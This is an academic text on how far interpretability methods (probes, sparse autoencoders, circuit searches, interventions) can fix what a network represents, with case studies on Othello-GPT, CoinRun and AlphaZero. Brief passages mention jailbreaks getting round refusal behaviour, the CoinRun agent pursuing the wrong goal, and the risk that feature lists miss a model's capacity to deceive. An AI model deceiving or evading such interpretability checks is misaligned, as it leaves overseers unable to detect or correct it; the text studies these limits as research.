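Buckner replies that the low-ranking chimpanzee could instead have learned that yellow objects behind red barriers produce the same behaviour as orange objects in the open. It would then take the banana without representing how anything looks to anyone. Any experiment has to give the animal some evidence about what the other one sees, and a sceptic can always say that the animal represents only that evidence.

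However many pictures of dogs a researcher uses to test a dog unit, a critic can say that the unit represents the pixel patterns that dogs produced in those pictures. If the researcher tests more pictures, the critic can add their patterns to the list.

Adapting an idea from Fred Dretske, Buckner proposes looking at how the cues change as the animal learns. If it drops cues that mislead it and takes up new ones, and it takes them up because they indicate what others see, then *what others see* is a better account of the content than any list of cues. The animal need not learn every cue or ever become perfectly reliable. He suggests three kinds of experiment:

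- Teach the animal new signs of seeing, such as sounds or changes in the lighting.
- Reverse a familiar cue, for example by making only the food in another animal's line of gaze safe to take.
- Let the animal see the barriers from one place and the food from another, and find out whether it can combine what it learned.

The animal's needs are also relevant. Lines of gaze matter to a chimpanzee only as evidence of what another animal sees, so Buckner expects its learning to converge on representing seeing. He does not think the same argument shows that chimpanzees represent the weight of the stones they carry, because they might represent only the effort of lifting, which matters to them for its own sake.

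A trained network usually has fixed weights, so it cannot change which cues it responds to. Researchers could resume training with pictures of hairless dogs and see whether the dog unit or another unit starts to respond to them. If the dog unit does, that supports the view that its content is *dog*. But people supply the labels, and if they had rewarded the network for finding rugs, the same unit might have become a rug detector. The same doubt applies to Bergman's frog, which learns to ignore air-gun pellets.

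### Success that fits both candidates

New pictures do not settle a state's content, and Martínez explains in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* why a complete record of its past successes and failures may not settle it either. He imagines a creature, Democritus, with a mechanism that turns on whenever something orange and round is near and makes Democritus eat it. Most such things are peaches, which are good for him.

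With invented numbers, suppose that his ancestors met 100 objects, of which 40 were orange and round. Of these, 36 were peaches, and there were no other peaches. Eating a peach was worth 5 units of fitness, eating any of the other 4 cost 1 unit, and leaving an object alone was worth nothing. We can describe the record in two ways:

| Description of the mechanism | Hits | False alarms | Total benefit |
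|---|---|---|---|
| Peach detector | 36, worth 5 each | 4, worth −1 each | 180 − 4 = 176 |
| Detector of orange, round things | 40, worth 4.4 each on average | None | 40 × 4.4 = 176 |

The second description counts the false alarms as hits and lowers the average value of a hit to compensate. Martínez shows that in such a case the mechanism's total benefit is always the same under both descriptions, so we cannot use that benefit to determine which one gives the mechanism's content.

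The record also leaves some new cases undecided. None of the ancestors met a white peach, so we cannot use their successes and failures to determine whether ignoring one would be a mistake. An experimenter could show Democritus a white peach and see that the mechanism stays off. This would confirm that whiteness prevents it from detecting the peach, but it would not settle whether the mechanism had failed. Staying off is a mistake if its content is *peach*, but not if its content is *orange, round thing*.

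Martínez thinks we should construct the content from all the relevant properties instead of choosing one. The properties of being orange, round and nutritious kept occurring together because peach trees produce more peaches. He identifies the content with the natural kind that this process maintains, so the mechanism represents peaches. Broader processes, such as the workings of the whole ecosystem, also keep these properties together, so he chooses the most specialised process, the one that keeps the smallest set of properties together.

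Experimenters can therefore also study the process that made the candidates occur together. For an image network, that process includes how people collected the training pictures. Huskies inherit their pointed ears and thick fur, but their pictures often contain snow because of where people photograph them. If a network relies on the snow, the process includes the photographers' habits, and it is unclear what natural kind those habits would maintain.

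### Candidates that agree on every input

No test set can separate two candidate contents that apply to exactly the same inputs, because a probe for one is also a probe for the other. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" are an example. The same problem arises for an image classifier when a real dog and a perfect model of one produce the same grid of pixels. The dog and the model are different things, but the classifier receives only the pixels.

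Interventions can sometimes separate rival contents that ordinary inputs cannot, because they can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. In Othello, the list of moves fully determines the board position, so a critic could say that Othello-GPT represents lists of moves that lead to certain positions, and not the positions themselves. Li and colleagues' tests included 1,000 cases in which they changed the network's state to match a board that no legal list of moves could produce. The rules still determine which moves would be legal on such a board, and the network predicted them with only 0.06 errors per case, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. This favours *board*, though the critic can still reply that the network represents a separate claim about the move list for each square, since changing one square would then change only one of those claims.

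### What the three views make of the survivors

Philosophers who think that a state has one precise content can use the state's function to choose among the contents that experiments have not ruled out. In Othello, a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. If Othello-GPT still predicts legal moves after a player passes, this favours *belongs to the player to move* over the rule about odd and even moves. If function doesn't settle the question either, a follower of Williamson can say that one of the remaining contents is correct but nobody will know which.

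Those who accept several contents need not treat the ones that experiments have not ruled out as rivals. A researcher who uses Fine's rule can treat them as the acceptable ways of making her claim precise, and assert whatever is true on all of them. Bergman's indeterminacy profile for Othello-GPT excludes *black*, because the "mine" direction was just as useful when the player to move was White. An interpretationist will compare how well the candidates predict the whole system's behaviour. If two of them do so equally well in every possible case, she will say there is nothing left to discover.

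The views differ most over the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. Suppose one of its internal states sends it to the right. On an account that derives content from training, the state may still mean *the coin is that way*, because going right earned a reward only when it led to the coin. If so, the state misrepresents where the coin is. Bergman would include both *coin* and *far end* in the state's profile, since both were present whenever the agent succeeded in training, so the state is now wrong about the coin and right about the far end. An interpretationist would say the agent was heading for the far end all along and has made no mistake.

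## Whether one internal part carries the concept

A researcher who says that a state inside the CoinRun agent misrepresents the coin has to be able to identify that state, but she can say that the agent was heading for the far end of the level without identifying anything inside it. Theories that derive content from function require a vehicle, meaning an internal state that carries the content, because on these theories training must have selected a particular state for something. Bergman's profiles also belong to states, whereas interpretationism doesn't require a vehicle.

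The dispute is now mostly about parts larger than single units. The part that carries the concept could be a direction across many units, a subspace (a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent), or a circuit.

### The case for parts

The best evidence that one internal part carries a concept comes when researchers find a direction in the network's activations, predict what changing it will do, and confirm the prediction on new inputs. Nanda and colleagues did this when they flipped discs in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. They could change one square and leave the other 63 alone. A separate part for each square would explain this, but there would be no reason to expect it if "the network represents the board" were just a summary of behaviour. The directions that make language models refuse requests are similar evidence.

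Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show the limits of such evidence. If changing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the prompts researchers tried. But the effect may not extend to new jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a linear probe was accurate but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change behaviour. In another case, removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit was brittle when the inputs changed.

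### Autoencoders of different sizes

Researchers looking for a refusal direction already have a concept in mind. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing a concept first, so many hoped autoencoders would reveal the network's own parts. If a network has a fixed set of parts, autoencoders of different sizes should find the same ones, at least once they are large enough.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on two language models find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. For GPT-2 Small, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer, with between 768 and 98,304 directions, and added directions from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. A new direction that reduced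 the reconstruction error carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed, while one that increased the error duplicated something the smaller autoencoder already represented.

An autoencoder with 1,536 directions had a direction for the phrase "make sure", while one with 768 had nothing close to it. On inputs that activated this direction, the smaller autoencoder's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger autoencoder's error rose much less, from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller autoencoder's set of directions was incomplete.

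To test whether the directions were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of an earlier autoencoder. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of such components, GPT-4o-mini picked the original direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The breakdown was far from complete, since the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions.

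Larger autoencoders tend to learn combinations because researchers train them with a penalty on total activation. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, with a blue square as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for *blue* and one for *square*. An autoencoder with six directions can have one for each colour and each shape, so its activations for a blue square add up to 2. An autoencoder with nine directions can have one for each combination. Its *blue square* direction, also of length 1, lies halfway between *blue* and *square* and needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both autoencoders reconstruct the blue square perfectly, but the second incurs a smaller penalty.

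Defenders of the view that individual parts carry concepts can point out that the network in this example does have separate parts for colour and shape, and that the larger autoencoder just fails to identify them. Leask and colleagues say they do not know whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task, and note that they did not study the largest autoencoders. Their results therefore count against treating an autoencoder's list as an inventory of the network's parts, but they don't show that the network has no such parts.

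### Autoencoders with different random seeds

A researcher may have a reason to choose one autoencoder size over another, but she has no reason to prefer one random seed, which sets the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 directions and was trained on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the directions of one autoencoder with those of the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

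They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine was at least 0.7, both for the weights that detect the direction and for those that write it back. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but a cosine that high is very unlikely to arise by chance in a space of 768 dimensions, where two random directions almost always have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero.

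Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their directions. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the directions still appeared in only one autoencoder. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 directions each shared 30%. Some of the unshared directions were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted when it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. A researcher who used another seed might never have found this direction.

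Autoencoders trained with the older penalty on total activation overlapped more than those that allow a fixed number of active directions per input. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a network's activations, but not a list of the features the network uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 directions, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each direction reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The average reappearance rate was 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models and autoencoders were different.

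The unstable directions also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable directions and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. They used more unstable directions because these are active less often. Removing the stable directions worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more. The unstable directions mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

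Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the instability arises because several sets of directions can describe the same subspace, just as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes. They tested this on artificial data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

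In GPT-2, too, the subspace from one run closely fitted the unstable directions from another. But by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, this subspace had about 60% as many dimensions as the whole layer, while the plane in the artificial data had only 2 of the 32 dimensions. Placing a concept's vehicle somewhere in so large a subspace does little to locate it. They also say they have not shown that every unstable direction arises in this way.

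Reappearance is still a useful test. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced hardly any stable directions, although labels for the directions could still score well. A direction that keeps reappearing is therefore better evidence of something in the trained network than a direction that only has a convincing label.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits raise the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One of them had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

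An algorithm can compute the XOR of two inputs, *a* and *b*, in more than one way. It can check whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, or it can check whether only *a* is 1 or only *b* is.

| *a* | *b* | At least one | Both | Only *a* | Only *b* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
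| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms give the same answers but have different intermediate steps. A researcher might hope to tell which one a network uses by looking for a part that carries "both" or a part that carries "only *a*".

Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for a circuit and then interpreted it. They found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, each with several valid interpretations. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for where the network carried it out. They tested each match by swapping in activations from another input and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Two candidate algorithms passed with perfect scores, each in several places in the network.

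This is stronger evidence against the view that one internal part carries the concept than the autoencoder results are, because the rival parts pass a causal test. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so few experiments could distinguish between the rival parts. Experiments on a larger task might rule some of them out.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied larger networks, using five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They tested a copying task in which a model that has seen "A B C D" must continue a later "A B C" with "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and used a fifth, mixed set as a control. They ran an automatic search for circuits three times for each model and word set, which produced 75 circuits.

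The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but so did the circuits from repeated searches on the same frequency band. Connections found only for one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most bands shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the models copy rare and common words with a single computation, and that the search finds one of several interchangeable circuits for it.

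To check whether their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit search found the difference. The copying result is still limited, because the tests could miss a specialised advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model, and the researchers did not examine features inside components.

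Many studies test a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection from its components, including connections that the search did not select. In this study, doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can look sufficient because of connections that are not part of it.

### Probes that find too much

A powerful probe can find a concept that the network does not use, as the two-layer probe for disc colours seems to have done in Othello-GPT. If a layer responds differently to every input, its activations identify the input, so a probe with no limit on its complexity could compute anything that depends on the input, whether or not the network does. Even a linear probe on a layer of *d* units can fit any yes-or-no labelling of *d* + 1 inputs, unless their activations all lie in one hyperplane. With 512 units, it could fit random labels for 513 pictures.

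Testing the probe on new pictures exposes this kind of memorising, but it does not always help with language, where the same words keep coming back. A control task deals with that. The researcher gives every word a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. With invented numbers for a probe that identifies nouns:

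| Probe | Nouns | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| Several layers | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The larger probe is more accurate, but the linear probe is better evidence about the network, because it cannot do nearly as well on labels that have nothing to do with grammar. The researcher can also train a probe on a network with random weights, to see how well it does without anything the network learned. Neither control shows that the network uses the information, so she still needs Harding's test. Barez and colleagues say that studies published between 2016 and 2019 used probes to find many kinds of information in networks, but they warn that the presence of information alone supports only limited conclusions.

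Researchers who use only linear probes may miss information that a network uses but that is not arranged along a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2's representations of the days of the week form a circle. The vehicle for the day would then be a plane, and a search limited to single directions might find only parts of it.

Successful interventions are also weak evidence if a researcher may match a network to an algorithm in any way she likes. Suppose the network and the algorithm give the same answers, and she wants to show that some layer carries the algorithm's intermediate steps. She can match each state of the algorithm to activations that already make the network give the right answer. Every swap will then have the same result in the network as in the algorithm, because she used the answers to choose the matches. To learn anything about the network, she has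 to limit the matching in advance, for instance to particular units or directions, so that the result depends on whether the network stores information that way.

### Smith's argument against a complete list

Paulo and Belrose credit Lewis Smith with the point that anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features seems to assume there is one correct way to divide the model into features. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions. He doubts the much stronger claim that networks do everything with such directions, and that each direction has one meaning people can understand on its own. A plan to make a model safe by listing its features and checking for dangerous ones depends on something like the stronger claim.

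He argues that some useful parts may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not stand for anything in the program's input. A researcher who tried to label it by looking at the inputs that activate it would probably fail or find a misleading pattern. To understand the counter, she would have to know how the rest of the program uses it.

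Smith takes another argument from Dennett. Suppose a chess program must consult a stored statement of how knights move before it can move one. It then has to read and apply that statement. If doing so required a second stored statement, applying the second would require a third, and so on without end. At some point the program must work without representing how it does so. Its knowledge of the rule would then be tacit, like the whole-system states that Angelou and Smith describe.

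The argument shows that not all of a network's abilities can depend on explicit representations, but it doesn't show which ones do. A model might represent an intention to deceive explicitly and still use tacit machinery to choose its words. Smith thinks that searching for features can reveal worrying examples, but he objects to treating a long list of features as a guarantee that nothing is missing.

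Defenders of a complete list could reply that the missing features exist but people cannot understand them. Smith considers this a separate hypothesis and admits it is hard to test on its own. He suggests looking for a structure that clearly does something in the network but does not work through directions.

### What a part computes

Even if a researcher finds a part that reappears and passes every causal test, she may be unable to tell from that part alone which function it computes. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf illustrate this with an electronic gate that can be described equally well as computing "and" or "or". The gate has two inputs and one output, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes "and". If low voltage means "true", it computes "or", because its output is then false only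 when both inputs are false.

This problem doesn't affect some functions, such as "not", because they stay the same when "true" and "false" change places. But such functions are rare, making up 4 of the 16 possible functions of two true-or-false inputs and 65,536 of the roughly 4.3 billion functions of five.

The same problem arises with arithmetic as with true and false. A box that receives 2 and 3 and returns 5 could be adding those numbers. If they are base-10 logarithms, it is multiplying 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000. Fresco and colleagues think the same uncertainty affects a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. To tell whether the neuron adds or multiplies, scientists have to look beyond it, for example at neighbouring structures.

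One could say that the gate computes either "and" or "or", without specifying which. Fresco and colleagues agree that this still predicts what the gate does, but it is less informative than either description alone, and they think it would end the investigation too early. Similarly, a coarse concept attribution still has predictive value, but it is less informative than a precise one and may end the investigation too early.

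In a neural network, evidence from outside a unit often helps determine what the unit represents. Suppose a unit is active only when two earlier units are, and tests with pictures show that one responds to fur and the other to snouts. If activity means "true", the unit signals that there is fur and a snout. If inactivity means "true", the unit signals, when off, that there is no fur or no snout. These descriptions agree about every picture, so the researcher has settled most of what she wanted to know. But she relied on evidence from outside the unit and assumed that the earlier units represent fur and snouts, which requires a theory of content. She therefore cannot determine the content from the computation alone.

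### Claims that need a named part

Retraining an autoencoder does not change the weights of the network it describes. If the network could tell dogs from other animals before, it still can, even if the retrained autoencoder no longer finds a "dog" direction. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board is also unaffected if it rests on evidence that the network's predictions follow the board and that changes inside the network have the expected effects. A researcher can defend both claims without saying that a particular direction is the only part of the network that carries the concept.

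A claim that some suitable part exists can also be true when several parts qualify. If several directions control refusal, for example, then a direction controls refusal. But without more evidence, the researcher can't say that she has found *the* refusal direction or *the* circuit for copying. To say that an autoencoder's direction is the network's own concept of Einstein, she would need to show at least that the direction reappears in autoencoders with other seeds and sizes and that the network uses it. Claims about how many concepts a network has are even harder to support, because the count changes with the size of the autoencoder.

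Teleosemanticists can still assign the function to something larger than a single part, such as a subspace or a group of interchangeable circuits. Training could have selected the group because of what its members do together. But if the vehicle becomes the whole layer, their view differs little from interpretationism. Interpretationists have to accept that some networks contain parts that can be changed one at a time with predictable results. Their view allows such parts, but they could not have located them from behaviour alone.

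An autoencoder's list of directions gives little support to the claim that a model lacks a concept. A researcher who finds no direction for deception in the list and concludes that the model has no such concept assumes that the list is complete. Another seed or a larger autoencoder might have produced the missing direction, or the model might deceive without having one.

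## Whether loose attributions predict what non-linguistic networks do

A researcher can use the claim that a chess network represents king safety to predict how it will play, even if she can't say which part of the network carries the concept or exactly what its content is. If her predictions are no better than those made without the concept, she has learned nothing about the network's play from the attribution. Freiesleben complains that machine learning researchers are often so vague about what it means to represent a human concept that they offer anecdotes instead of testable hypotheses. Barez and colleagues report more recent calls for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

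### A test of meaning

A coarse attribution is informative about a network if it predicts the network's behavior in new cases better than a rival account that leaves out the concept, and if the prediction could have failed.

Suppose a researcher collects 200 pairs of chess positions. The two positions in a pair have the same pieces, but in one of them White's king is more exposed. If the network has the concept of king safety, it should usually rate the safer position higher for White. A rival account says that the network only counts pieces, in which case it should have no preference. With invented results:

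| Why the king is exposed | Pairs | Network prefers the safer position |
|---|---|---|
| No pawns in front of it, and enemy pieces nearby | 120 | 114 |
| No pawns in front of it | 40 | 36 |
| Enemy pieces nearby | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 170 |

"King safety" correctly predicts which position the network prefers in 170 of 200 pairs (85%). Someone who believed the rival account could only guess, and would be right in about 100. The attribution would have failed if the network had preferred the safer position only half the time.

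A more exact attribution predicts the network's choices even better. If the network's concept is *pawns in front of the king*, the network should prefer the safer position in the first two rows and have no preference in the third. It preferred the safer position in 150 of the 160 pairs in the first two rows and split evenly on the 40 pairs in the third. The coarse attribution was therefore informative, but it wrongly predicted a preference in the third row.

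The researcher needs the same controls as for a probe, namely an untrained network and shuffled labels. She also needs to include positions where king safety leads to different predictions than simpler cues, such as whether the queens are still on the board. Researchers had to move the coin in CoinRun for the same reason.

The researcher needs to state both accounts precisely before she sees the results. Otherwise, anyone could make a rival account fit every result by adding exceptions, and she could protect her own attribution by deciding that a king was safe after all whenever the network rated the position highly.

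Passing the test does not settle what a concept is. Block's enormous lookup table would pass if it gave the right answers. A follower of Dennett will say that passing is most of what it takes to have the concept, while someone who thinks that content depends on function will treat it as evidence of having the concept. Both can agree that they have no reason to accept an attribution with no predictive advantage.

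### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates the likely result from any position and assigns a probability to each possible move. A search procedure then uses these estimates to look ahead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studies the network without the search. Because the network had never seen a human game, it could not have picked up human concepts by imitating people.

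They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, one function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with separate scores for features like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers also wrote 116 functions of their own. For most concepts, they trained linear probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They did this at each depth of the network and at many stages of its million-step training.

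Probes on the raw board and on the untrained network did poorly for many concepts, and probes for random labels scored zero throughout. Scores for many real concepts stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. With more training, they rose quickly across the early layers and usually levelled off by about the tenth of the network's 20 blocks of layers.

For graded concepts, the score was *r*², the share of a concept's variation that the probe accounts for. In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report an *r*² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall evaluation. Some concepts failed the test. For instance, the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop was hard to read from any layer.

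A successful probe predicts a concept's value from the network's activations, which is not yet a prediction about what the network does. To get closer to its behaviour, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's own evaluation, *v*, from the concepts:

*v* ≈ tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ + *b*)

Here each *c* is the value of a concept, and each *w* is a weight for how much that concept counts. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of the network's own evaluations. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) gained weight early in training. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility did not grow substantially until about 32,000 steps.

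If these weights describe how AlphaZero plays, versions from different stages of training should make different kinds of mistakes. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, examined games between such versions before seeing the other results. The version trained for 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version trained for 16,000, and he attributed this to the earlier version's crude understanding of material. The version trained for 64,000 steps then beat the 32,000-step version by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety, because the earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own.

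This is good support for a coarse attribution, since the weights and Kramnik's expert judgement came from different evidence and agreed. But Kramnik was only one judge, and he also thought the version with 64,000 steps was somewhat stronger in every respect. A stricter test would have used positions chosen in advance to distinguish "it has learned about king safety" from the rival claim that more training improves all of its play.

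The label "king safety" also doesn't specify whose notion of king safety the network has. Stockfish calculates king safety with a formula, while Kramnik judges it from the experience of thousands of games. The two will agree about many positions, and the study doesn't show which of them AlphaZero is closer to when they disagree.

Some evidence suggests that the exact attribution is wrong for Stockfish's overall evaluation. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's errors were largest. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They suggest that the difference comes from how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further ahead in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation function does not need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through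 an exchange, so its network does need to account for it.

This result rules out the claim that AlphaZero represents Stockfish's evaluation, but not the looser claim that AlphaZero evaluates positions. A third claim, that AlphaZero's evaluation includes captures that are about to happen, explains errors that the Stockfish claim does not. But the researchers arrived at it after seeing those errors, so it needs testing on new positions. They say this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they examined, so they did not search for a striking case.

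A low probe score is harder to interpret. As AlphaZero improved, Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from the network and then harder. AlphaZero may have stopped representing threats in a form that linear probes can read, or it may have started to weigh them differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues point out that such scores depend on both which threats exist and how much weight each is given. They found that narrower concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, were easier to predict. Splitting "threats" into narrower concepts therefore helps show where a coarse attribution went wrong.

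Probing a second training run of AlphaZero showed that concepts developed in much the same way as in the first. But networks with similar concepts can still prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. Four training runs of AlphaZero gave one of them, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. Someone who knew only that all four networks had concepts of material, mobility and king safety could predict that each would choose a sensible reply, but not which one.

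McGrath and colleagues did not change the network's activations, and they acknowledge that a probe may have detected something that merely accompanies a concept. Changing the board instead is difficult because chess concepts are hard to vary separately. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, later intervened on AlphaZero's network. They found a vector for each strategic theme, using a set of 100 puzzles built around that theme. Adding some of the vector to the network's activations could make it choose the right move more often in that theme's puzzles. The vectors that had been most accurate on new positions helped most. The themes have only loose names, such as "square vacancy", so a loosely named concept can predict the effect of an intervention.

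### Concepts without names

AlphaZero plays better than any human, so some of what it has learned may have no name in chess books. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They counted something as a concept only if another player, human or machine, could learn it and use it to solve new problems. The requirement that it help with new problems makes their criterion close to the test of meaning.

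They found candidate concepts as follows:

1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the network, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had considered.
3. They looked for a vector *v* that separated the preferred line from the others.

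If *z*⁺ is the network's activations at some point in the preferred line, and *z*⁻ its activations at the same point in a worse line, the vector had to satisfy

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every point. Of the vectors that did, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They reversed the inequality for plans that succeed by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

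They then tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than the same students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Selecting students ruled out 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The researchers dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not explain their vectors better than human games did.

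The comparison shows that the examples carried useful information, but not all of it was specific to the concept. Students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The examples may therefore have helped partly by improving the students' chess in general.

Schut and colleagues then gave puzzles to four of the world's top grandmasters. Each grandmaster tried four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

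| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every grandmaster improved, but the sample is too small to support much more than that. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for 8, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If a rise and a fall had been equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 concepts that changed would have risen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Their counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.3 when calculated in the usual way across concepts, so the result is less certain than the published figure suggests.

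After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters might also have learned something more general, which is to look for stranger moves whatever concept the puzzle illustrates. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. They describe no control for it like the one they used for the student networks. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then tried the same final puzzles. If this group had improved as much, the result would have supported "AlphaZero plays surprising moves" but not the existence of 13 separate concepts.

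A verbal description can convey very little of a concept, as one example shows. In one of the concept's puzzles, the grandmaster immediately moved a bishop to a natural square. In AlphaZero's solution, the bishop first goes elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moves to the grandmaster's square a move later. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, so White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That sacrifice would lose the game if the pawn had not moved. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards.

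Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term and defensive goals, but warn that such descriptions may not capture its full depth. The description fits many good plans and would not lead anyone to that bishop move. Researchers can use the vector to find more positions that illustrate the concept, and here those positions are a better guide than the description, as we would expect from Beck's argument about the limits of our words. But the vector specifies only the vehicle, so researchers can use it to choose puzzles without knowing what the chosen positions have in common.

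Another case shows why a single correct answer is weak evidence of having a concept. Schut and colleagues describe a concept that involves gaining space while accepting a loss of material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed a finer point of the plan behind it. In a later puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because of a reply that seemed to let Black keep the extra material. A coarse attribution, "the grandmaster understands playing for space", would have predicted the first answer but not the second.

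### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Researchers know that AlphaZero plans, because its designers gave it a search procedure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies an agent with no built-in search procedure. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Earlier researchers had noticed that this kind of agent solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move. That suggests the agent plans, but it does not show what it would be planning with.

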